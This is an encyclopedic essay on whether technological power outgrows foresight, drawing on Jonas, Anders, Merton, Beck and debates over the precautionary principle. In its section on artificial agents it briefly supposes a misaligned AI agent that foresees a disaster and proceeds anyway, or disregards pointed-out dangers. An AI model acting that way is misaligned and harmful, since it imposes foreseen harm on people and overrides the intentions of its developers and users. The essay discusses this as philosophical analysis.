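# Does technological power outgrow foresight? The thesis in modern civilization and its application to artificial agents

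## What does it mean for power to outgrow foresight?

In the philosophy and sociology of technology, the claim that technological power outgrows foresight means that people's ability to change the world grows faster than their ability to predict the results, so unforeseen consequences increase. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for it on the grounds that the effects of modern technology extend so far in space and time. Readers often count the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Charles Perrow among its supporters. Beck described modern societies as preoccupied with risks of their own making, and Perrow argued that the structure of some technical systems makes accidents inevitable. Much of the early writing on the subject dates from the decades after 1945 and responds to nuclear weapons.

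Power here means the ability to change the world on purpose, whether through tools, organisation or intelligence. Reach is how far the effects of an action extend in space, time and the number of things affected. Foresight is the ability to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. A farmer who digs a ditch can foresee most of what the ditch will do. An engineer who diverts a river has more power, and the diversion has more reach: it alters wells, fisheries and harvests in places the engineer may never visit. In its standard form the argument runs:

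1. Technology extends the reach of action.
2. Foresight grows more slowly than reach.
3. So unforeseen consequences grow.

Few people dispute that technology extends the reach of human action. They mostly disagree about whether foresight must lag behind. Those who think it must give reasons ranging from the complexity of the systems involved to the novelty of each invention.

The thesis is stronger than the popular "law of unintended consequences". According to Econlib, an economics reference site, that law holds that people's actions, and especially those of governments, always have unanticipated or unintended effects. The law would be true even if the number of such effects stayed the same from century to century, but the thesis requires that number to grow as power does.

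### Three readings of "grow"

Suppose an action has 1,000 consequences and the actor foresees half of them, leaving 500 unforeseen. Technology then extends the action's reach tenfold, giving it 10,000 consequences, and forecasting improves so much that the actor foresees 90% of them. The actor now misses 1,000, twice as many as before, despite much better foresight. To keep the number at 500, the actor would need to foresee 95%.

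| Case | Consequences | Share foreseen | Number foreseen | Number unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original action | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Tenfold reach, same foresight | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tenfold reach, better foresight | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tenfold reach, break-even | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 | 500 |

If an action has N consequences and the actor foresees a share f of them, the actor misses N × (1 − f). When N grows by some factor, the number missed stays the same only if the missed share, 1 − f, shrinks by the same factor. For example, an actor who foresees 95% of consequences would need to foresee 99.5% after a tenfold increase in N, and 99.95% after another, to keep the number missed from growing.

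So "unforeseen consequences grow" can be both true and false of the same case, depending on the measure. Here, the share of consequences that went unforeseen fell from 50% to 10%, while the number of unforeseen consequences rose from 500 to 1,000. The expected harm from them could have risen or fallen.

The example also shows that the second premise is imprecise. The number of consequences the actor foresaw rose eighteenfold, from 500 to 9,000, while reach rose only tenfold. By that measure foresight outgrew reach, yet the number of surprises still doubled. The unforeseen share rises only if correct predictions grow by a smaller factor than consequences, whereas the number of unforeseen consequences rises whenever greater reach adds more consequences than forecasters add correct predictions. Here, it added 9,000 consequences and forecasters added 8,500 predictions. The claim about number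 is therefore much easier to defend than the claim about share. Evidence that science and forecasting have improved may refute the claim about share without refuting the claim about number.

Most people who worry about technology are concerned with expected harm, which is the probability of each unforeseen consequence multiplied by its severity, summed over all of them. Actors cannot calculate this item by item for effects they have not thought of, but they can estimate the total from how often similar actions have gone wrong, much as an insurer prices fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. The total can fall even as the number of unforeseen consequences rises. If the original 500 carried 10 units of expected harm each and the later 1,000 carry 4 each, the total drops from 5,000 units to 4,000. That could easily happen if forecasters look for the worst effects first and leave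 the trivial ones unexamined. The total could also rise while the number stays at 500. If an actor extended the action from a valley to a continent, each unforeseen consequence might do far more damage, and a single very large one could outweigh all the rest.

Some unforeseen consequences are good, so an increase in their number is not necessarily bad. Econlib's example of a beneficial unintended effect is Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people seeking their own gain promote the public interest.

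Counting consequences is convenient, but the total depends on how they are listed. A flood that ruins forty farms could be one consequence or forty, so a claim that the number of consequences has changed means little unless they are counted the same way before and after. Measuring harm depends less on the list, since forty ruined farms are the same loss either way.

### Unforeseen, unforeseeable and unheeded

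An unforeseen consequence is a result that the actor did not predict, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Suppose a town council widens a road to shorten the drive to work. People move further out because the drive is quicker, and within three years traffic is as bad as before. Nobody on the council predicted this, although a traffic engineer might have.

An unforeseeable consequence is one that no one could have predicted with the knowledge and methods available at the time. If an eighteenth-century potter had glazed bowls with an attractive local ore that happened to be radioactive, the potter could not have foreseen that customers would fall ill, because radioactivity was not discovered until more than a hundred years later.

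An unheeded consequence is one that somebody predicted but that those who acted ignored or accepted. A brewery's chemist reports that a new drain will kill the trout downstream. The directors read the report, decide that a longer pipe would cost too much, and build the drain, which kills the trout.

Of these cases, the potter's supports the thesis most strongly, because no amount of care or consultation would have helped. The council's queue is weaker evidence, because the relevant knowledge existed and the council could have asked for it. The dead trout are evidence about the directors' priorities, but not about the limits of prediction.

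In an organisation, it can be unclear whether a harm was unforeseen or was foreseen and mishandled. If the chemist's report never left the laboratory, the chemist predicted the dead trout but the directors did not. Whether the brewery failed to foresee the harm or mishandled what it knew then depends on whether "the actor" means the directors or the whole firm. Many real disasters have this structure, so anyone who uses them as evidence has to say whose foresight they are judging.

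Parvin and Pollock (2020) argue in *Unintended by Design* that people invoke "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. The brewery's directors, for example, can truthfully say that killing trout was an unintended consequence while leaving out the report they read.

### Merton, von Neumann and Anders

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave an early systematic account of such surprises in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton chose the word "unanticipated" with some care, since people can anticipate a consequence they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy, for example, anticipates that the patient's hair will fall out but does not intend it. Merton and other writers later used "unanticipated" and "unintended" interchangeably.

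Merton traced unanticipated consequences to five sources. The first is ignorance, when the actor lacks the relevant knowledge or cannot spare the time and effort to get it. The second is error, as when people repeat what worked before and fail to notice that circumstances have changed. The third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the intended result so much that one does not look beyond it. The fourth is basic values, which can lead people to do what they think right without asking what will follow. The fifth is public prediction, which can change the behaviour it describes and so defeat itself. Merton's example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which helped spread the labour organisation that slowed this trend.

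Ignorance and error limit what an actor can predict. Immediate interest and basic values keep people from considering consequences at all, and better forecasting would not fix that. None of Merton's five causes depends on technology, since a medieval bishop was as liable to them as a modern ministry is. Merton explained why surprises happen, but the thesis also needs a reason why they would become more numerous.

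In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that the industrial revolution had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, all of which sped up large operations. Because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, people mostly used the extra speed to carry out larger operations in the same time, rather than to finish the same tasks sooner. Operations therefore covered larger areas, and by 1955 the area affected was approaching the size of the earth. This is a clear argument for the premise that technology extends reach, and it explains how that happens.

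Von Neumann offers the thesis less support on foresight. He attributed the crisis he described to a lack of room and to political units too small for the technology, and he expected physical prediction to keep up. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He wrote that the main difficulty in deliberately changing the climate was predicting the effects in detail, and that knowledge of the atmosphere was "rapidly approaching a level that would permit such prediction". But he thought experience showed that the political and social changes that follow new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong.

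He himself thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably arrive in about the same time. Seventy years later, neither has happened. But the claim that social effects are always hard to predict describes a constant limit on foresight. It doesn't imply that foresight falls further behind as power grows. His remedy, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" rather than a general recipe, suits a constant limit.

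The philosopher Günther Anders came closer to stating the gap itself. The central idea of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; translated in full in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*), is the "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. The gap opens when one human faculty advances and the others stay where they were. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) describes gaps between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the machine and the human body. Anders was one of the first to examine the atomic bomb philosophically in any detail (Pollman, *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*). The hydrogen bomb was his main example, because people could build it but could not adequately imagine what it would do. In a 1957 newspaper essay, reproduced in part on the website Aphelis, he wrote that "we are unable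 to conceive what we can construct".

Only the gap between making and imagining bears directly on foresight, and even that gap corresponds only loosely to a failure of foresight. The people who designed the hydrogen bomb could calculate its blast and estimate the dead, but Anders thought they didn't grasp what those figures meant. Chiarello reads him the same way in *Do poderio tecnológico ao dever de responsabilidade*, an article on Anders and Jonas, arguing that the failure is more than a lack of knowledge and extends to feeling and the sense of responsibility. Anders's proposed cure confirms this reading. He wanted people to stretch their moral imagination through deliberate exercises, and he took music as his model for how feeling can expand. Music may well enlarge a person's sympathies, but it doesn't help an engineer predict whether a dam will hold.

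### Foresight, wisdom and restraint

Anders's gap is therefore close to a different and more familiar complaint, that power outgrows wisdom or restraint. Wisdom here means good judgement about what is worth doing, and restraint means the ability to hold back from what one could do. An actor can lack either and still have good foresight.

We can tell the complaints apart by imagining that the actor had a complete and accurate forecast before acting. The problem was a lack of foresight if the actor would then have chosen differently and avoided the harm, but not if it would have gone ahead anyway. With such a forecast, the town council that widened its road would probably have spent the money on something else. But two hostile states may each know exactly how an arms race will harm them and continue because neither trusts the other to stop. Their remedy, if there is one, is a treaty rather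 than a better forecast.

People often merge the two complaints, and the founding texts make this easy to do. Rufus Pollock's personal website lists von Neumann's essay as an "early example of awareness of the Wisdom Gap". The label partly fits because von Neumann ends by asking for patience, flexibility and intelligence, but it leaves out what he wrote about prediction. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt raises a related fear, that people might become permanently unable to think and speak about the things they can nevertheless do. Someone in that condition might predict the effects of a machine and still be unable to say what those effects mean.

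Separating the complaints matters for assigning blame as well as for choosing remedies. Dawsey, writing from a Marxist position, objects that Anders treats the gap as a failing of human beings in general, and so overlooks social classes and the influence of profit and competition on technology. The objection is stronger against the thesis about foresight, because saying that humanity failed to foresee a harm excuses those who did foresee it but carried on because stopping would have cost them more.

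### Why the thesis matters for artificial agents

An artificial agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Some people think an agent able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident. They reason that an agent would need to understand the world very well to do that much damage, and so would see the catastrophe coming. It would therefore cause one only if it wanted to, or at least did not mind. If they are right, developers who succeed in giving a powerful agent good goals have little else to fear from it.

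The thesis responds to the inference from an agent's power to its foresight. In the worked example, the actor who foresees 90% of the consequences is far more competent than the one who foresees 50%, but misses twice as many because its actions have ten times as many consequences. The understanding an agent needs to produce a large effect may cover only some of that effect's other consequences. Greater competence then brings both larger actions and better predictions, and it is an open question which grows faster.

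The reply has to meet a stricter standard than the example does, because a defender must show that some of the consequences a capable agent misses would be very harmful. This is the claim about expected harm. Showing that the agent misses many consequences is not enough, since an agent that predicted large harms reliably and small ones badly would constantly surprise people without causing a catastrophe.

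The agent must also have failed to foresee the harm. A misaligned agent, meaning one with goals or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend, might predict a disaster and proceed anyway. The disaster would then be an unheeded consequence, like the brewery's trout, and the competence argument already allows for such cases. The same is true of recklessness, in which an agent disregards dangers that are evident or that someone has pointed out to it.

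Most writing that connects Anders with AI concerns actors other than the AI agent itself. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism*, for example, applies the Promethean gap to the people who build and use AI systems, who lose their sense of what their actions mean as the effects grow. People could have this gap while the systems predict well, and the reverse is also possible. Evidence from human history bears on an agent's own foresight only if the causes that limited human foresight would also limit the agent's. A civilization of many actors who know different things may be a poor model for a single agent.

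## Why did Hans Jonas think prediction must fall behind power?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York, set out the thesis in *Technology and Responsibility*, a 1972 lecture in Los Angeles that the journal *Social Research* printed the following year. He developed the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). According to *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis, 2019), the book became a standard reference for the environmental movement, which read it selectively. Anders had complained that people cannot imagine what they are able to make, and Jonas asked how people should act if they cannot predict the effects of their actions.

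### Short reach, short foresight

The lecture opens with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how human beings cross the winter sea, net birds and fish, and plough the earth year after year. Jonas was struck by how little harm any of this does. The chorus calls the Earth deathless and unwearied despite the ploughing, and he read the sea as equally inexhaustible. People could build and ruin cities, but nature went on as before.

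Jonas argued that people once had no need of "a long arm of predictive knowledge" because their power did not reach far, and he thought earlier ethics reflected this. Its maxims, such as loving one's neighbour, concern people who are alive now and within reach, and following them takes knowledge of the situation at hand. Kant held that a person of ordinary intelligence could see what duty required without being able to anticipate events. Nobody blamed people for the remote results of a well-meant and well-considered act.

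Jonas worried about the gap between the foresight people have and the foresight their power requires, which can widen even while forecasting improves. He did not claim that people in antiquity had good foresight. They left the long run to chance, fate or providence, and could do so safely because so little of it depended on them.

Jonas's history is open to question. He wrote that human inroads into nature were superficial "as seen by himself", meaning as ancient people saw them. If ancient farmers exhausted soils or permanently cleared forests without noticing, then human power already exceeded foresight in some places, and modern technology made an old problem larger. The thesis could still be true, since it only requires the gap between power and foresight to grow. Jonas's claim that modern action is new in kind, and so needs a new ethics, would be harder to defend.

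### Spread, duration, irreversibility and accumulation

Jonas argued that the effects of modern action, unlike those of earlier action, spread across the world and last for generations, even when the people acting have some nearby purpose in mind. Many of these effects are also irreversible. This matters because people often make up for a lack of foresight by correcting their mistakes. A gardener who cannot predict where a shrub will thrive can plant it and move it later. When nobody can undo an action, people have to foresee the mistakes they could otherwise have corrected.

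The most important part of Jonas's argument is that the effects of technology accumulate. Suppose the farmers in a valley start digging wells. The first well draws on a full aquifer, and nobody notices any change. By the hundredth, the water table has dropped, the streams run low, and most farms have switched to thirstier crops because water was cheap. The next farmer to dig can learn little from the first farmer's experience, because the wells in between have changed the valley. Jonas thought technology does this to the whole world, moving through "none but unprecedented situations, for which the lessons of experience are powerless". He added that accumulation can eventually destroy what the whole series of actions depended on, as when the aquifer runs dry.

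Wide and lasting effects make prediction harder. Long enough records might help a forecaster cope with them, but those records go out of date as the effects accumulate. Jonas also did not expect technology to pause while people caught up. Theis summarises his view that each innovation spreads quickly around the world, and that competition, population growth and the hope of an ever better life drive further innovation.

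### Foresight and judgement

Near the end of the lecture, Jonas called for a new kind of humility because of "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" and over "our power to evaluate and to judge". He was describing two shortfalls, one in foresight and one in judgment, and his examples illustrate them unequally.

One example is the prospect that biologists will learn to slow or stop ageing. Jonas reasoned that if everyone lived much longer, births would have to fall, leaving fewer young people. If people abolished death, they would have to abolish procreation too, and the world would lose the newcomers who see it afresh. These consequences were not hard to foresee, but Jonas found it hard to say how good or bad they would be. A complete forecast would not make the decision easier, and he thought earlier ethics could not help either, because it took mortality for granted.

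He treated the control of behaviour by drugs or brain implants similarly. He set aside "the question of undesirable side-effects" and objected that such methods take something from a person's dignity even when they work as planned. Only his ecological example, in which nobody suspected damage to the biosphere until it appeared, is mainly about failed prediction.

Jonas blamed the shortfall in judgement on modern science. Science had treated first nature and then human beings as free of value, he argued, and this had eroded the grounds for defending any norm. "We need wisdom most when we believe in it least," he wrote. Whether or not he was right, this is a version of the complaint that power outgrows wisdom.

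### Is the lag necessary?

Jonas stated the lag itself in a single sentence. Knowledge ought to match the causal scale of human action, he wrote, but it "cannot really be thus commensurate". He then restated the point: predictive knowledge "falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act". "Cannot" claims that the lag is necessary, while "falls behind" reports only that it exists. He gave no separate argument for the stronger claim. The best one available to him runs through accumulation:

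1. The effects of technology accumulate and change the conditions in which people later act.
2. So people later act in situations without precedent.
3. People predict by drawing on their experience of similar situations.
4. So their predictions of technology's effects fall short.

Jonas supported the first premise by pointing to the damage that had given rise to the science of ecology. He stated the second premise too strongly, because a situation can be new in some ways and familiar in others, just as a valley has changed by the time its hundredth well is dug but water there still runs downhill.

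The third premise, which he left unstated, is the weakest. People predict from general laws as well as from precedent, and a law can apply to cases nobody has encountered. Engineers calculated the orbits of satellites before anyone had launched one. Von Neumann expected that people could also use physics to predict the effects of deliberate changes to the climate, which would also have been unprecedented. The premise is more plausible for social effects, where forecasters have few reliable laws and depend heavily on precedent.

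Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that prediction falls short. To show that the shortfall grows with power, Jonas also needed to show that new situations arise faster than people learn to deal with them. He suggested this when he wrote that technological change "constantly overtakes" the conditions in which it began, but he gave no measure of either speed. A proof would require a formal account of prediction, which he did not attempt.

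Elsewhere he was less pessimistic about foresight. He wrote that obligations to distant generations arose only with "our novel powers and range of prescience", thereby conceding that foresight had lengthened too. He also wanted his new ethics to look ahead to "a predictable real future". In the book's preface, quoted in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), he granted that science can lengthen foresight but held that foresight will still fall short of what technology sets in motion. Later in the book, he reasonably described ecology as an infant science whose predictions were "at this time still uncertain". He also doubted whether anyone would ever be able to compute the ecological whole, but that was a guess about the science's future.

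Some of his readers have put the point more strongly than Jonas did. The Claremont Review of Books' summary of the book says that the power to act grows exponentially while the power to anticipate the results "tends to shrink". Jonas's argument requires only that foresight grow too slowly to keep up with power.

Jonas feared effects that concern "the total condition of nature on our globe" or the kind of creatures that will live on it. In the terms used earlier, his claim is about expected harm. He had little interest in the number or share of consequences that go unforeseen.

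### The duty to know and the heuristics of fear

Jonas drew two duties from the lag of prediction behind power. People who wield great power must learn as much as they can about its effects, and ignorance "no longer provides … an alibi". They must also admit what they do not know, since Jonas thought knowledge could not match the scale of action. When they can learn no more, their ignorance becomes a reason for restraint, which he called the second best to wisdom.

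Both duties serve a general imperative, one version of which reads: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Jonas addressed it to governments more than to individuals, because no private person acts on that scale. He doubted that elected governments could follow it, since they answer to present interests and the unborn have no lobby. *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit* (Moser, 2016) describes him as reversing the usual direction of responsibility. Rulers used to demand that their subjects justify themselves, but Jonas thought the powerful must justify themselves to those vulnerable to their power. His model was a parent's responsibility for a newborn.

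The lecture left open what would motivate people to act against distant dangers. Fear makes people act when a danger is near enough to hit them, but it fails for distant ones, which usually look small and innocent at first. Jonas thought that awe of the sacred might have motivated people, but he did not think anyone could revive religion for that purpose.

In the book he proposed a "heuristics of fear", which means using fear to discover what matters. Dinneen describes two duties, the first of which is to imagine the distant harm with the help of the best available science. The second is to let the thought affect us, which takes practice because the victims will be strangers born long after our own deaths. Jonas contrasted this cultivated fear with the fear of violent death in Hobbes, which nobody has to learn. He therefore thought ordinary fear could mostly guard against nuclear war, and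 he worried more about a gradual catastrophe caused by growth in production, consumption and population.

Jonas started from fear rather than hope because he believed that people recognise evil more readily than good. "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want," he wrote. *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, from the Center for Humans and Nature, connects this belief with his view of human beings as limited products of evolution. In the lecture, Jonas asked whether schools should give children drugs to make them willing to learn. A parent who recoils from the idea, and asks why, may discover that they care about a child's own reasons for learning as well as the results. The parent learns this even if no school ever gives children such drugs. Jonas said that knowledge of mere possibilities, though too weak for prediction, is enough for this purpose. The heuristics of fear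 is therefore mainly a remedy for poor judgement, much like Anders's exercises for the moral imagination, and does not improve foresight.

### The bad forecast before the good

Jonas's best-known rule is that when forecasts conflict, decision-makers should give "the prophecy of doom" priority over "the prophecy of bliss". His two reasons were that the stakes are large and that predictions are inadequate. The rule depends on both, because people could try things and learn from the results if the stakes were small, and could act on the most accurate prediction if predictions were reliable.

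Many writers regard this rule as an ancestor of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious threats before there is proof of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces one of these rules, which gives evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety, to Jonas. It also reports John Harris and Søren Holm's objection that people who systematically discount the evidence on one side will end up with a distorted picture of the world and may do more harm than good in the long run.

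The objection is a good one against a rule about what to believe, but much weaker against a rule about what to do. A homeowner can believe that a fire is very unlikely and still insure the house. Jonas called his rule "pragmatic", and it is best read as a rule for action.

He also defended prophets of doom. They predict disaster in order to prevent it, so he thought it would be unjust to mock them later because things had not turned out so badly. That is fair, and Merton called this kind of forecast a self-defeating prediction. But such forecasts are hard to check. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, either people heeded the warning or the warning was wrong, and finding out which requires separately examining how people responded.

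### When inaction is dangerous too

The rule is easy to apply when one option is risky and the other is safe. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson devised a harder case in 1997, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add a large amount of iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others think the lake will recover without it, and others think the lake will die either way. Everyone agrees the iron acetate will harm land animals that drink the water. Hansson scored the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

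| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules, but here they lead to opposite choices. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, which in this case is doing nothing. Minimax regret means comparing each result with the best that anyone could have achieved in the same circumstances and choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is the treatment. Hansson defends maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people forgo.

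Jonas's rule does not decide between the options, because each has its own prophecy of doom. Under maximin, the authorities would leave the lake untreated only because a dead lake with harmful water is worse than a dead lake, and they would give up any chance that the treatment offered. If they could estimate probabilities and were willing to decide by the average result, they would treat the lake whenever the first group of scientists was more than five-twelfths (about 42%) likely to be right. But estimating that probability requires the kind of knowledge that Jonas thought was missing.

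Jonas would have said a lake is too small a stake for his rule, so suppose the climate is in danger instead. Warming might destroy civilization, and reflecting sunlight might prevent that or cause a famine just as bad. Under Jonas's axiom, nobody may ever make the existence or the essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action". If doing nothing counts as action, the axiom forbids both options. If it doesn't, people must stand by during a disaster they might have stopped, which fits badly with a duty to the future.

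The Claremont Review of Books suggests a solution by reading the axiom as directed against the belief that people must improve the human lot whatever the consequences. On that reading, the axiom forbids gambling with humanity for the sake of a better life, but not necessarily to prevent extinction. This restriction is sensible, but decision-makers must still compare two catastrophes, and they can't do so without some idea of how likely each one is.

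The same difficulty affects Jonas's politics. He thought rich societies would have to accept austerity, and he considered whether only a well-meaning tyranny, perhaps helped by public deception, could impose it. Anyone who applied his own rule to that idea would find many reasons to fear it. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as exercises in the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten citizens into changing voluntarily while they still could. This reading makes Jonas less authoritarian, but it doesn't explain how to weigh the dangers of a remedy against the dangers it is meant to remove.

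### Does the rule forbid everything?

Critics have turned cases like these into a general objection. *The Paralyzing Principle*, a 2002 Cato Institute article, grants that precaution makes sense in ordinary life, where people buy smoke alarms and insurance against unlikely losses. But regulation carries risks too. A government that bans a new medicine may spare some patients its side effects but leave others to die of the disease. A rule against every risky option would forbid both the medicine and the ban, so it could not guide the choice between them.

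Jonas's axiom avoids most of this because it applies only to stakes that affect humanity as a whole, so a government can weigh the risks of a medicine or a motorway in the usual way. Two gaps remain. First, Jonas protected the essence of humanity as well as its existence, and he worried about genetic modification and longer lives on that ground. A determined opponent could invoke the same ground against a great many technologies. Second, one can imagine almost anything leading to extinction. A new motorway, for example, might carry a traveller who starts an epidemic that kills everyone. For this reason Jeroen Hopster and others require a doom scenario to reach some minimum of plausibility before it justifies precautions, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Daniel Steel adds a test of consistency: a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend a precaution that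 it would also recommend against.

Stephen Gardiner worked out a more exact restriction in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, which is a poor rule in general. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, because 6 is better than 5. It does so even if the better circumstances are 99% likely, when the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, would use maximin only when four conditions hold:

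1. Decision-makers have no knowledge of the probabilities, or only very unreliable knowledge.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Buying home insurance fits these conditions well, because the premium is a small, certain cost and being left without a home is unacceptable. On climate change, Gardiner thinks people mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example about which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about the rule itself.

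Hansson's lake does not meet the conditions of Gardiner's rule. The lake may die whether or not anyone acts, so doing nothing does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. The same is true of the climate case in which both options could end in catastrophe. Gardiner's rule does not apply to such cases, so it doesn't contradict itself as a blanket ban on risk would. That answers the charge that precaution forbids everything, but it also means the rule offers no help in some of the decisions where people would most want it.

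Gardiner's first condition plays the same role in his argument as the lag does in Jonas's, but it is a much weaker assumption. It requires only that nobody can give reliable odds in the case at hand, which could be true of some decisions even in a century when forecasting was improving faster than technology.

Other philosophers doubt that a single rule is enough. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a direct reply to Gardiner, describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares two possible reasons why worst cases should matter so much. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities, while risk-avoidance gives extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues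 that risk-avoidance is the better foundation. If so, people could have good reason to refuse a gamble with humanity's survival even if they knew the exact odds, and much of Jonas's practical advice would stand whether or not prediction falls behind power.

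## What did Ulrich Beck add with the risk society?

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) published *Risikogesellschaft* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. It sold some 60,000 copies within five years. *Considering Risk*, by Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, calls this unprecedented for a social science book other than a textbook. The English translation, *Risk Society*, appeared in 1992. While Jonas had asked how people should act if they cannot predict the effects of their power, Beck asked what happens to the insurers, courts and regulators that modern societies rely on to deal with those effects. He thought these institutions had coped with the accidents of early industry but could not cope with nuclear, chemical, genetic and ecological hazards.

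### From factory accidents to reactors

In early factories, owners often blamed workers for their own injuries. Culver, Egner and colleagues' *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011) includes parts of their conversation with Beck about these disputes. He called insurance "the key answer" to the uncertainties of industry because it gave societies a technical way to handle bitter conflicts over who had caused the harm.

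Insurance works well for such accidents because they are numerous and mostly independent. Suppose 100,000 workers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a hand in a given year. Nobody knows which workers will be hurt, but about 100 will be, and in most years the number is between 80 and 120. So an insurer can set a premium that covers the claims and leaves a profit.

Now suppose the same 100,000 people live around a chemical plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exploding and injuring all of them. The average is still 100 injuries a year, but an explosion would injure everyone at once. The plant is hard to insure because the insurer must be able to pay 100,000 claims together. If the plant is the first of its kind, it is even harder to insure, because there is no record to show whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

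In the London lecture *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) said that the newer hazards cross borders and have incalculable consequences. Some, such as nuclear waste, take so long to do harm that nobody can reliably say when the harm will end. Nobody can reliably assign blame for others, such as financial crises, because their chains of causes are so long. Compensation also fails, since no payment can restore a climate that has changed irreversibly.

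Beck added that trial and error fails in many areas, because nobody can permit "just a small amount of nuclear energy" or of genetically modified food. This goes too far, since engineers ran small experimental reactors before they built power stations, and plant breeders can grow a modified crop in a closed greenhouse. But small trials cannot reveal effects that appear only at full scale or after several decades, such as climate change.

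### Manufactured uncertainty and organized irresponsibility

Beck called the new kind of hazard "manufactured uncertainty" because human decisions and the growth of knowledge create it. *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* contrasts it with natural disasters, which come from outside society, and with the calculable risks that insurers cover. Society imposes manufactured uncertainties on everyone, so no individual can avoid them. In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture in Seoul, Beck dated the change to the late 1960s and said that the new hazards are mostly impossible to see or smell, so people learn of them only through scientific tests.

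Beck used the term "organized irresponsibility" for arrangements in which many institutions share responsibility for a hazard and none has to answer for it. Suppose a dozen factories discharge waste into a river, each within its legal limit, and the fish die. The regulator set each limit using the best available study, and the scientists studied one substance at a time, as the regulator had asked. No one broke the law, so a court can't convict anyone. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), he argued that business, science and politics jointly produce the great modern hazards in this way.

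Organized irresponsibility is not by itself evidence of poor foresight, because somebody may have foreseen the harm, as with the brewery's trout. The remedy would then be a law that limits the total discharge.

Beck called the wider process "reflexive modernization", by which he meant that society had to confront its own side effects, which were undermining the institutions that produced them. The name is easily misread as meaning that society had begun to reflect on itself. 公法评论's *Reflexive Modernisation and Late Modernity*, a summary of a 1994 book by Beck, Anthony Giddens and Scott Lash, quotes him on processes that are "blind and deaf to their own effects and threats". People may start to reflect later, once they are arguing about the damage.

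### Does knowledge or ignorance drive the change?

Giddens, a British sociologist, developed similar ideas largely independently. He distinguished external risk, such as a bad harvest, from manufactured risk, which growing knowledge creates through its effect on the world. But Giddens thought knowledge drove the change to a new kind of modernity, while Beck thought ignorance did. Beck devoted a chapter of *World Risk Society* (1999) to the dispute, titled "Knowledge or Unawareness?"

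Giddens's view rests on what he called the double hermeneutic. Social scientists study people who already have ideas about their own lives, and those people take up the findings and change how they live. Couples who know the divorce rate may marry later or sign a prenuptial contract, and so change the rate that the next researcher measures. Merton had noticed the same effect in public predictions. If this effect is common, a society that studies itself more will not necessarily become easier to predict.

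For Beck, the main cause was non-knowledge, meaning what a society does not know about its own effects, including the gaps it is unaware of. Böschen, Kratzer and May (2006) make the same point in *Nebenfolgen* when they argue that the unintended side effects of successful modernization drive the process. Anders's Promethean gap and Jonas's predictive lag both concern an actor who falls short of some task, whereas Beck's non-knowledge belongs to a whole society, and much of it concerns questions nobody has thought to ask.

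Beck's own example suggests that both men were partly right. About forty-five years passed between the discovery of CFC coolants and the first warning, in 1974, that they destroyed the ozone layer. Ignorance allowed the damage to build up, but governments could respond only once chemists had worked out what was happening. Beck's theory also depends on knowledge, since he held that people can detect the new hazards only with the help of science.

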